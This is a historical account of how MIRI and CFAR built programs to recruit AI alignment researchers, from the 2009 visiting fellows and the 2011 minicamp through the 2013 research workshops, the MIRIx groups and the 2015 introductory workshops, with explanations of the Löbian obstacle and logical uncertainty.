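# Origins of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program

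## What was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, and what came before it at MIRI and CFAR?

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a three-week residential course that prepared people for technical research in AI alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, first ran it in July 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even once the systems are far better than those users at a wide variety of tasks. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, MIRI and CFAR's call for a later edition, gives a similar definition.

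CFAR had grown out of MIRI only three years before. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, had been inviting people to live and work at MIRI's expense since 2009. Some of the same people had therefore been housing promising newcomers in the San Francisco Bay Area long before the summer of 2015, though their goals for the newcomers changed a good deal over that time.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

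MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. According to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. For the first four years, the organization consisted only of Yudkowsky. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the organization started to grow in 2004 and that by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, which remained the case until 2013.

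The institute's best-known outreach was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI and other emerging technology. Louie Helm (2011), then the institute's director of development, reported more than 900 attendees at that year's Summit in New York. The institute also ran Less Wrong, an online community that had formed around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking.

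In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser explained why the institute, an AI organization, taught people to reason well. He argued that people must predict an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence, correctly beforehand because they can't learn by repeated trials. To do that, they first need to get past their ordinary biases. The rationality work also helped raise money. Muehlhauser estimated that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the money the institute raised in its 2011 summer drive.

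What research there was concerned "Friendly AI", which Muehlhauser defined in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013) as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. Stability is much of the difficulty, since an AI that rewrites its own code must keep the same goals through every rewrite. He divided the open problems into philosophical ones, which nobody could yet state precisely, and mathematical ones. One philosophical problem was how to work out what humans would value on reflection. His example of a mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle", named for a theorem in logic. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble proving that a successor which reasons the same way is safe to trust. The hope was to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time.

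"Friendly AI" is an older and narrower term than "alignment". It describes a particular machine that the institute hoped someone would build, while alignment covers any way of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

By the end of 2012 the institute had published little of this work. For the first twelve years, Muehlhauser lists only a few nontechnical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. Yudkowsky had done much more, but a good part of it was not yet written up. A newcomer could not learn the subject just by reading, which gave the institute a reason to bring people to its researchers.

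### The Santa Clara house and the visiting fellows

Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay worked with Yudkowsky in the summer of 2006, and the institute took interns in 2008. In the summer of 2009, 15 Less Wrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara "with whiteboards, existential risk-reducing projects, and the ambition to learn and do", according to Salamon (2009) in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*. (SIAI stood for the institute's full name; existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Salamon wrote the call that December to turn the summer into a year-round program with rolling admission, and asked applicants to write to her directly.

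Fellows could research decision theory, write academic papers about AI risk, plan a popular book, improve the Less Wrong wiki or edit The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a visitor's probability estimates into forecasts. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of vacation on the 2009 program and worked for part of that time on the Summit's website. Salamon wanted people who got things done, aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk. She also listed fourteen optional extras, including "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", a legal background and skill at web design.

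The institute covered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but paid no stipend. Stays ran from a week to three months. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Jasen Murray, who was by then running the program, and some of Murray's colleagues. They estimated that the program cost about $15,000 a month and that the institute spent $500,000 a year in total. At that rate, a full year of the program would have taken more than a third of the institute's spending. Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about stipends. In one sentence every fellow receives $1,500 a month on top of room and board, and in the next only Murray and two others do. The second version is probably right, since it fits Salamon's 2009 terms.

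Fellows were then trying to model "friendliness" and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilizations. Murray said they had also worked on decision theory. But the institute's staff described the program to Karnofsky mostly as a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and said it had almost paid for itself in donations.

It did find at least one important recruit, Muehlhauser. He had assumed that he "wasn't special enough" to apply even as an unpaid fellow, until Helm talked him into it over Skype. Within nine months of his first contact he was executive director. This was an excellent result for an organization that needed management, but it is weak evidence of whether the same format could find mathematicians.

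### From the minicamp to CFAR

The fellowship in that form ended in March 2011. Murray's next project was a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp capped at ten participants. The facilities the institute had rented for it came with a free week at the start, which Salamon used for a shorter course. She announced the course in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), and it ran in Berkeley from May 28 to June 4. The institute received 112 applications for just over 20 places.

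Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani were the instructors. They planned sixteen sessions of three hours each:

- eight on rationality, including quick numerical estimates and the use of Bayes' theorem in daily life
- five on social skills, down to body language and dress
- three on existential risk

The institute paid for tuition, room and board. Salamon said it did so because reducing existential risk required more rational and effective people, who could train to do the research, fund it or exert influence in other ways. She cited the visiting fellows program as evidence that such gatherings worked, so there is a record that the minicamp grew out of that program.

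In an anonymous exit survey, which Salamon (2012) reported in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, participants' median answer was 10 out of 10 on whether they were glad they came and 7.5 on whether their lives would go significantly differently as a result. The second figure deserves little weight because, as one reader objected under Salamon's post, people are poor judges of such effects, especially right after the event.

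The organizers later recalled taking the camp's success as a reason to found a new organization. This fits the chronology in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which dates CFAR's articles of incorporation to July 18, 2011, about six weeks after the minicamp and during the boot camp. The corporation was first named the Feynman Foundation. In its August strategic plan, the institute said it would encourage a new organization to take up the kind of teaching it had done that summer. It is less clear whether anyone had this in mind before the minicamp. Answering the question *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization* in 2019, an early staff member said that by early 2012 the plan was already for CFAR to rely on the institute at first and separate some months later. Another commenter had the impression that the question was less settled during the first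 boot camp.

Muehlhauser gave two reasons for the split. The institute wanted to concentrate on AI, and having two organizations would let the many people who saw no connection between rationality and AI risk support whichever one they cared about.

The project used the working names "Rationality Org" and "Rationality Group" until the institute announced the final name in its *Progress Report, April 2012*. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch lists the founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and himself. All four taught at the three minicamps of 2012, together with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The camps cost $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight, and Salamon warned that even these fees would not sustain them in the long run.

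Launching CFAR took staff time from its parent institute. Around the turn of 2012, two of the institute's seven staff, Salamon and Yudkowsky, were building CFAR's curriculum, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings*. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) called the creation of CFAR perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, but also the main reason it was "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be. He wrote that CFAR had "recently" obtained tax-exempt status. Rice and Naik date that approval a year earlier, to July 26, 2011, but they give the same date for the approval of the articles of incorporation, so the two events may have been confused. By December 2012 the institute was describing CFAR as "now-separate".

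CFAR also dropped AI safety from its standard workshops after the 2012 minicamps, which still had a class or two on it. The subject remained a large part of Salamon's motivation.

### The turn to mathematics in 2013

After rationality training was spun off, the Summit was the institute's other big activity outside research. A reader of the 2011 plan had asked why the institute was not spinning off the Summit too, and in late 2012 Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired it. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of mostly movement-building had produced a community of support and a pool of potential researchers, and that these were now good enough. The institute then took the name MIRI, and on April 11, 2013 it held a party in San Francisco to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute.

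Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that supporters were anxious to see a shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for one since his appointment. The final decision came after dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more than 20 outsiders.

He argued for cutting outreach because it was not clear that more of it would do much good, and because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were starting to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

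He then had to choose among kinds of research. He thought MIRI's explanatory papers had been very useful, but enough of them existed already and Nick Bostrom's book on machine superintelligence was on its way. He still valued strategic research, on how AI will develop and which interventions might help, and one staff member, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But few people could do it well, and most of the existing analysis was not written down clearly enough for others to catch up. He thought a mathematician with the right background, by contrast, could quickly grasp a well-stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about AI. He preferred mathematics to Friendly AI philosophy for much the same reasons. He also believed that MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical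 side.

Muehlhauser supported the point about mathematicians with an anecdote in the strategy post and again in *MIRI's April newsletter* (2013). Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had read and commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its posting. This shows that a precise result could get attention from people who would have ignored an essay on AI risk. Karnofsky had complained two years earlier that the institute had few impressive achievements and that its publications were in philosophy, so this attention was worth having. Still, commenting on a draft takes an afternoon at most, and MIRI needed people who would stay for years. The comparative advantage was also fragile because it depended so heavily on one man.

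At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Muehlhauser had been in no rush to hire, because money was limited and he thought small research workshops, at around $5,000 each, were a cheaper way to learn which people and methods produced results. MIRI still offered visiting fellowships, but it now asked for "mathematically-inclined researchers" and used the fellowships mainly to get them up to speed on its research agenda. It no longer sought web designers and event organizers, as Salamon had in her 2009 call.

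The institute had proposed a course for this purpose in its expansion plans of August 2011. It would be a two-week summer program for young people who had qualified for olympiad training in mathematics or computing, or who had placed in the top 50 on the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. They would learn some decision theory and related subjects, try research and perhaps join the team. But the proposal depended on fundraising growing by $500,000, and a year later Muehlhauser described fundraising as "a challenge".

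Meanwhile, four of the six instructors from the 2012 minicamps had left MIRI and founded CFAR. Only Yudkowsky, MIRI's sole researcher, and Muehlhauser, its director, remained. CFAR held seven main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014. Every August from 2012, it also ran SPARC, a free camp on mathematics and rationality for high school students, which by 2013 lasted nearly two weeks.

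## How did MIRI's research workshops work, and what did they teach it about finding researchers?

MIRI's research workshops began as an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky spent a week working at the institute's Berkeley headquarters with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute, told its donors about "A Week of Friendly AI Math".

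MIRI had held one such meeting before, on decision theory, in March 2010. According to MIRI's review of 2013, it led to a mailing list on which people outside the institute did much of the later work on the subject. Herreshoff had already worked with Yudkowsky in the summer of 2009.

### What the four people found

Christiano arrived with an idea about how a formal system could describe itself. The group spent most of the week proving that one version after another would fail, and didn't find one that worked until the day after the workshop was due to end. This may be why the donor newsletter gives November 17 as the last day and MIRI's later report gives November 18.

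The idea concerns a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936. It states that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. If the language could, it could also express "this sentence is false", which would be true exactly when it was false.

Christiano replaced truth with probability, so the awkward sentence becomes something like "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30%". A system with exact access to its own probabilities would contradict itself. If it assigned less than 30%, the sentence would be true and should have received 100%, but if it assigned 30% or more, the sentence would be false and should have received zero. Christiano's system assigns 30% but can determine its own figure only to within a small range around 30%. That range can be as narrow as anyone likes but never shrinks to the exact number,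 so the contradiction doesn't arise.

The four proved that such a system exists but did not show how to compute one, and they wrote up the result as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Gowers commented on this draft.

Muehlhauser found the week "surprisingly productive" and planned more workshops like it, to serve as cheap trials before he hired anyone. He estimated that each would cost $5,000, assuming four to eight participants. Every workshop in 2013 had at least eight, so the cost was probably higher. He was also relying on a single success by four hand-picked people, one of whom had brought the main idea with him.

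### The Löbian obstacle

One problem came up repeatedly at the workshops. An AI acts only after proving, in some formal logic, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. If it could foresee everything the successor would do, the successor would hardly be cleverer than it is, so it knows only that the successor will act on proofs. To approve the successor, it must therefore be able to argue that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. When both use the same logic, the AI has to trust that logic's proofs before seeing them.

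Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Let T be any consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and S any sentence:

> If T can prove "if T proves S, then S", then T can prove S.

Suppose that S is "opening this valve is safe". The AI knows nothing about the valve and wants only to be able to say that a proof of S would be reliable. The following steps, all of which T can carry out itself, turn that modest wish into a proof of S:

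1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". Logicians have known how to build such self-referring sentences since Kurt Gödel's work.
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining that fact with L, T proves S.
3. T trusts its proofs of S. So if T proves L, then S.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself, so T has now proved L.
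5. By step 2, T proves S.

The same steps work for "opening this valve is dangerous" and for "1 = 2". An AI that trusted every proof in its own logic could therefore prove anything, so its proofs would be useless for judging what is safe.

It could still trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Benya Fallenstein, who attended four of the five workshops in 2013, proposed a way around this called "parametric polymorphism". Roughly, the logic contains a counter whose value it leaves unspecified, and proofs can be trusted if the counter is above zero. Each act of trust lowers the counter by one. A mathematician working outside the logic can set the counter as high as necessary, so it need not run out.

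Yudkowsky and Herreshoff collected several such methods in a paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents like themselves, as one tile follows another in a repeating pattern. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of the draft, credits the first two workshops with refining the research. According to the paper's abstract, which Muehlhauser (2013) passed on to supporters in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, the methods showed that an agent could avoid the obstacle, but the basic question of how agents that deal in probabilities should decide remained open.

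Researchers were still working on that question twelve years later. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had not shown that such agents tile, and the 2025 paper sketches basic tiling results. Armstrong and Abram Demski, the paper's first author, had both attended workshops in 2013.

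### The workshops of 2013

| Dates | Participants | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| April 3–24 | 12 | as many open problems as possible |
| July 8–14 | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical omniscience |
| September 7–13 | 11 | decision theory |
| November 23–29 | 11 | self-reflective agents, logical omniscience |
| December 14–20 | 13 | self-reflective agents, logical omniscience |

Standard probability theory assumes "logical omniscience", meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A real reasoner may know how to compute the trillionth digit of pi and still have to guess what it is.

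The workshops took place in Berkeley, except for the November one, which the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford. Each opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address, and the participants then worked on those problems together. Seven more people came for the first day only. One of them, the mathematician Nik Weaver, gave a tutorial in December on his response to the tiling paper.

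MIRI held the April workshop to find out quickly which problems were tractable and who was good at working on them. It planned for all 12 people to attend until April 11 and for the original four to continue for another two weeks, but five stayed throughout. They improved Christiano's logic and Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and made progress on a third problem that Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, had been studying.

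LaVictoire's problem was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In his version, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both programs end up cooperating rather than waiting for each other forever. This is because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem, which also prevents an AI from trusting its successor, implies that such a proof therefore exists.

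Muehlhauser judged that the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one. The main result in July was negative. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the group proved that a system that learns to believe every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" may end up giving zero probability to some true statements of a slightly more complex form, such as "for every number there is another that stands in this relation to it".

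In September the participants mostly formulated problems. They also made some progress on "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

The November work continued in December, when the organizers changed the procedure. Earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December group wrote rough drafts of theirs during the workshop and the days after it. These became the seven short technical reports that MIRI released soon afterwards. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives an example of what the group was working on. If you learn that exactly 90% of the numbers up to some huge limit have a certain property, you should be 90% confident that an arbitrary number in that range has it. Demski's method, the best earlier one, would leave you at about 50%.

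### Who got in

MIRI chose the participants, but from June 2013 anyone could apply through its website. MIRI (2013) invited people with "a strong mathematics background" to apply for the September workshop even if the dates didn't suit them, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly.

By the end of the year MIRI had received 227 applications, not counting spam and applications from people who were plainly unable to do mathematical research. It had processed 180 of them and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23, roughly a dozen people, had had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

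The participant lists suggest that people normally got in through the application form, even if MIRI already knew them. The five workshops had 35 different participants. Twelve of them attended the April workshop, before the form existed, and the other 23 first came in July or later. There were also 23 successful applicants, though the match could be a coincidence. The 23 later participants include Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, whom MIRI already knew from the institute's 2010 decision theory workshop.

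(The count depends on using the right list for April. MIRI's archive page repeats the July names there by mistake, which would give a total of only 33. With the names that MIRI announced in March 2013, the total is 35, the same as Muehlhauser's.)

Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three were faculty at the level of assistant professor or above, and most of the rest were graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Three of the 35 were women.

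When asked how happy they were that they had come, first-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10. That is a good score, but the 2011 minicamp got a 10 on nearly the same question. Enjoying a week of mathematics also doesn't mean someone will make a career of it. According to the lists, 21 of the 35 came to only one workshop that year.

### Muehlhauser's verdict

Muehlhauser had set three aims for the workshops and MIRI's written descriptions of open problems: to identify researchers to hire, introduce more people to the research agenda, and make progress on the problems. In his review, he judged that they had achieved all three, though the second less fully than he had hoped.

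His impression was that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. He more or less admitted that this was a low standard, since MIRI had not previously tried to publish such work. Counting unpublished work as well, he thought Yudkowsky alone had done far more between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and all its workshops did in 2013.

He was disappointed that the participants were so inexperienced. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Older researchers would have known more of the related results and been better at writing papers for peer review.

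He had also hoped that more people would continue the work on their own after going home. His explanation is in tension with the original case for mathematics, which was partly that a mathematician could work on a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's beliefs about AI. He still thought this was possible, but he now believed that researchers made more progress when they thought of the work as Friendly AI research, because someone with only a journal article in mind could spend all day on a question very close to MIRI's and produce nothing MIRI could use. If he was right, MIRI needed people to understand why it had picked these problems, as well as to have mathematical talent, and a day or two of tutorials left little time to explain its reasons.

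Unclear writing was another obstacle. The complaint he heard most often from the top researchers he wanted to work with was that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. Writing more clearly was slow, and the tiling paper alone had taken about two months of researchers' time. MIRI therefore tried having Yudkowsky post rough notes to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned the notes into readable articles.

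Some outsiders doubted that MIRI was looking for the right people. In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student who had been on the list for the April workshop, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said that technical problems attract extremely intelligent people more easily than strategic ones do, and that he wanted such people to think about strategy as well. He was already getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on Bostrom's draft book. Steinhardt replied that this was a bit oversimplified, because people have different skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the problem.

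In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that MIRI would hold research workshops and leave growing the community to CFAR as far as it could. By Muehlhauser's account, though, the workshops were doing some research and some community building.

### The first hires

In March 2014, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI had hired two of the 2013 participants, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as full-time researchers (*One Medical Expansion of MIRI*, 2014). They had reached MIRI by very different routes.

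Fallenstein had been contributing new results since April 2013 and was one of the people the workshops relied on. Soares was a Google employee who attended only the December workshop. He had prepared by working through much of the list of recommended courses that MIRI put online in March 2013, and Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have attended otherwise. At the workshop he showed that he could both do mathematics and write, and one of the seven reports is his. *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* shows that he was soon running the organization. Though only one case, this suggested that a motivated person could learn the material in months and that MIRI didn't have to look only for people who were already trained mathematicians.

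The next workshop, from May 3 to 11, 2014, was closed to newcomers, so MIRI could not use it to find new researchers. Muehlhauser presented this as an experiment, reasoning that a group of past participants could skip most of the introductions and go straight to current research. MIRI listed nine participants, including all four from November 2012, and gave the topics as decision theory and tiling agents.

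LaVictoire also attended and became the third participant to join the staff. MIRI listed him under the technology company Quixey in May 2014 and as one of its own people by May 2015. He had probably joined by March 2015, when MIRI published his introduction to Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky had once been MIRI's only full-time technical researcher, but *2014 in review* counts four at about that time, and LaVictoire is the most likely fourth.

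Of the 34 people besides Yudkowsky who attended in 2013, MIRI had hired three by the spring of 2015. Other participants joined later. Critch, the CFAR founder, had attended in both April and July 2013 and joined in September 2015. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) also announced that MIRI would hire Bárász later that year. Herreshoff, who had attended the first workshop, did not join until 2017, according to MIRI (2017).

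Three researchers in about two years was a real gain for a small institute, but it was slow. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had entered 2014 with several open problems and "very few people available to do the work". He put most of that year's research effort into attracting newcomers and making the material easier to learn.

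## What did MIRIx groups and the introductory workshops of 2015 add?

After the May 2014 workshop for past participants, MIRI planned more like it. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), newcomers needed better tutorials and more time to think about the problems before they could contribute much. MIRI therefore needed other ways to bring in new people.

The plan mentioned advertisements in a magazine for mathematicians and cash prizes for solving particular problems. MIRI would also publish the Sequences as a book, because it had noticed that the people who contributed most had read them. It hoped to give tutorials in many cities, perhaps at one- or two-day workshops that did not attempt new research. Two weeks before the plan came out, MIRI had begun to pay for workshops that other people ran.

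### Money for local groups

On May 29, 2014, MIRI announced MIRIx, a program to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who wanted to organize their own workshops on Friendly AI. A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI's papers together, eating snacks, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could spend several days on one research problem. MIRI reimbursed the organizers' expenses and, in some cases, offered to have a researcher attend the first meeting, in person or over Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

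On its page about the program, MIRI gave three reasons for paying:

- to get more people thinking about AI safety
- to find researchers to invite to its main workshops
- to find researchers to hire

MIRI considered MIRIx important for recruiting, calling it "a key component of our prospecting and development pipeline" in its review of 2014, published in March 2015. By then it had started paying especially productive participants to do part-time research from home, and it had contracted one participant, James Cook, to help run the program. MIRIx also suited an organization with few staff, because local organizers did most of the work of a meeting. Muehlhauser said the research program had grown more slowly in 2014 than he wanted because MIRI lacked staff.

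By March 2015 there were 14 active MIRIx groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop, or about six per group. Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If the number of groups stayed about the same, they averaged two or three sponsored events each that year, though some may have met more often at their own expense.

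MIRI later wrote a guide advising these groups to start from their own questions instead of trying to absorb the existing papers first. MIRI ended the program in 2024.

### Los Angeles, Oxford and Waterloo

The Los Angeles group was older than MIRIx. Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, started it with Abram Demski in April 2014, according to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. One of the organizers later recalled that they had called their meetings something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI objected that this made it sound as if MIRI ran them. MIRI suggested "MIRIx", by analogy with TEDx, the independently organized offshoots of the TED talks. The idea of funding such groups may also have come from MIRI's contact with this one, but that is a guess.

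The group met for the second time on June 14, at an institute of the University of Southern California, and MIRI paid for the food. In the notice, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting*, the organizer wrote that people would not need experience in AI but would probably need some in mathematics, and that anyone who could follow MIRI's publications should be fine. This requirement was much stricter than the one for getting money from MIRI. The organizer also ruled out practical questions, such as how to make an approximate reasoner fast enough for the real world, because the group wanted its research to reduce existential risk and not add to it.

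The Los Angeles group did original research. At one meeting, for example, members came up with *The Bayes Score Meliorizer*, a proposal for predicting the truth of logical statements, and posted it the same day. A longer project was the "Benford test", which Garrabrant proposed in the second half of 2014. It is named after Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers about 30% begin with the digit 1.

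The test uses a list of numbers so huge that no computer could ever work them out. Each number either begins with 1 or doesn't, but if no fast program can find a pattern in the answers, a sensible reasoner should treat them like flips of a biased coin. To pass, a method must consider the numbers one after another, with limited time for each, and settle on a probability of about 30% that a given number begins with 1. The group tried for about six months without success. In March 2015 Garrabrant found a method that passed, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly".

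The Oxford workshop of July 2014 was a meeting of established researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted it and named eight attendees, including Bostrom, Christiano and the philosopher Toby Ord. They worked on MIRI's technical agenda, a list of open problems it was about to publish. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, later thanked the workshop for this in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which it wrote partly for people applying for its grants. The work was useful, but it had little to do with MIRI's stated reasons for funding MIRIx, because the attendees were already thinking about AI safety and MIRI knew how to reach them.

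Four people met at the University of Waterloo in Canada on February 7, 2015. Sam Eisenstat, who studied pure mathematics there, had picked three papers on how to assign probabilities to logical statements, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. Eisenstat told the local Less Wrong mailing list that night that the group had spent most of its time reading through Christiano's paper (*MIRIxUW workshop report*, 2015). They worked out why it made sense to use a certain measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities when updating beliefs. Eisenstat also explained why some methods closely related to Fallenstein's are "dogmatic", meaning roughly that they treat some things as too certain for any evidence to change, and conjectured that Fallenstein's method was dogmatic too.

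The meeting also showed how much a newcomer had to learn. Eisenstat counted five fields that Christiano's paper drew on and thought logic was the most important. A week later, in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) proposed that the group continue with the same three papers and that beginners read four chapters of a logic textbook, each about ten pages long. He wasn't sure whether this was too fast or too slow, and offered to set aside time at the start for anyone who was stuck. Few visiting lecturers could have adjusted so closely to four people, but the group depended on having someone like Eisenstat.

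### Three days on one topic

MIRI held six introductory workshops in Berkeley in the summer of 2015. It invited many of the most promising people from its applicant list and the MIRIx groups, and about 25 had confirmed their interest by March.

| Dates in 2015 | Topic | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| May 4–6 | decision theory | 9 |
| May 29–31 | logical uncertainty | 11 |
| June 12–14 | decision theory | 11 |
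| June 26–28 | Vingean reflection | 11 |
| August 7–9 | logical uncertainty | 11 |
| August 28–30 | decision theory | 11 |

Decision theory asks which action an agent should choose, and MIRI was particularly interested in cases where others can predict the agent's reasoning or run a copy of it. The Los Angeles and Waterloo groups were studying logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Bourgon gives two requirements for a solution. First, if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs must add up to at most 1. Second, someone who has seen enough digits of pi should expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without a proof.

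The Löbian obstacle is part of a wider problem called Vingean reflection, which is how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The term refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that people can't predict exactly what a mind smarter than their own will do.

According to MIRI's lists, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire attended all six workshops, along with 40 other people who each came to one, five to seven at a time. At least five of the 40 had been to a research workshop in 2013, but most seem to have been new. The six workshops took 18 days in total, whereas the five workshops of 2013 took 50 days and had 35 participants. The drawback was that everyone who had been on MIRI's research staff that spring spent those 18 days teaching and talking to newcomers.

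The research workshops usually lasted a week, leaving several days after the tutorials to try to prove something. An introductory workshop covered the open problems in one topic and gave people time to begin a project. In 2014, MIRI had considered limiting these meetings to lectures and questions, but the first one also set aside time for writing posts for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public research forum that MIRI launched in 2015. A post is much easier to finish than a paper, and other people could take up the idea after the workshop.

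One conjecture from the first workshop concerned how an agent chooses between actions. The agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But if it is a fixed program, it will in fact take only one, and from the false assumption that it takes another, it can prove anything. Garrabrant informally suggested at the workshop that the length of the proofs might help. He hoped, roughly, that the real consequences of an action would have shorter proofs than the absurd ones. Eisenstat, who also attended, showed that both this conjecture and a later revision of it were false. The August workshop on decision theory returned to the subject, and two of its participants, Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, share credit with Garrabrant, Eisenstat and LaVictoire for unpublished results on it.

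MIRI eventually rejected this approach to the problem, though it still gave it some thought. The episode is still evidence in the format's favor, because in three days the workshop gave two newcomers a question precise enough for one to refute the other's answer.

### How Garrabrant and Eisenstat reached MIRI

Garrabrant had been thinking about logical uncertainty since 2013. That December he described an idea to Demski, who he thought was "just a smart person" at his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the same problem. He had attended a MIRI workshop that July, but Garrabrant had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb".

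In August 2014, four months after they started the Los Angeles group, the two visited MIRI to talk about logical uncertainty. The following March, Garrabrant asked Muehlhauser for a summer job so that he could turn his solution to the Benford test into a paper, and MIRI made him a contractor instead. He went to his first MIRI workshop in May and to the fellows program in July, and MIRI announced that he was joining its full-time research team in December 2015.

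*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) lists as co-authors three other people who attended the introductory workshops: Demski, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd. All three were at universities in Los Angeles.

In February 2016 Garrabrant found a way to meet both of Bourgon's requirements. He treated probabilities as prices at which a gambler could bet. If no gambler who starts with a limited amount of money can win without limit, the probabilities will pass the Benford test and become consistent with one another in the long run. He and Jessica Taylor, who had joined MIRI the previous August, worked out the core of the proof that day. He called the theory logical induction, and had reached it about ten months after setting himself the goal.

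Eisenstat's route is less well documented. He sent his two messages about the Waterloo meetings to James Cook as well as to the mailing list. This was probably the Cook whom MIRI contracted to help with MIRIx, and if so, MIRI could easily have heard about Eisenstat through him. Eisenstat attended the May workshop, three months after the first Waterloo meeting, and MIRI listed his affiliation as Twitter. He joined the staff from Google only in April 2017, according to MIRI's announcement that spring.

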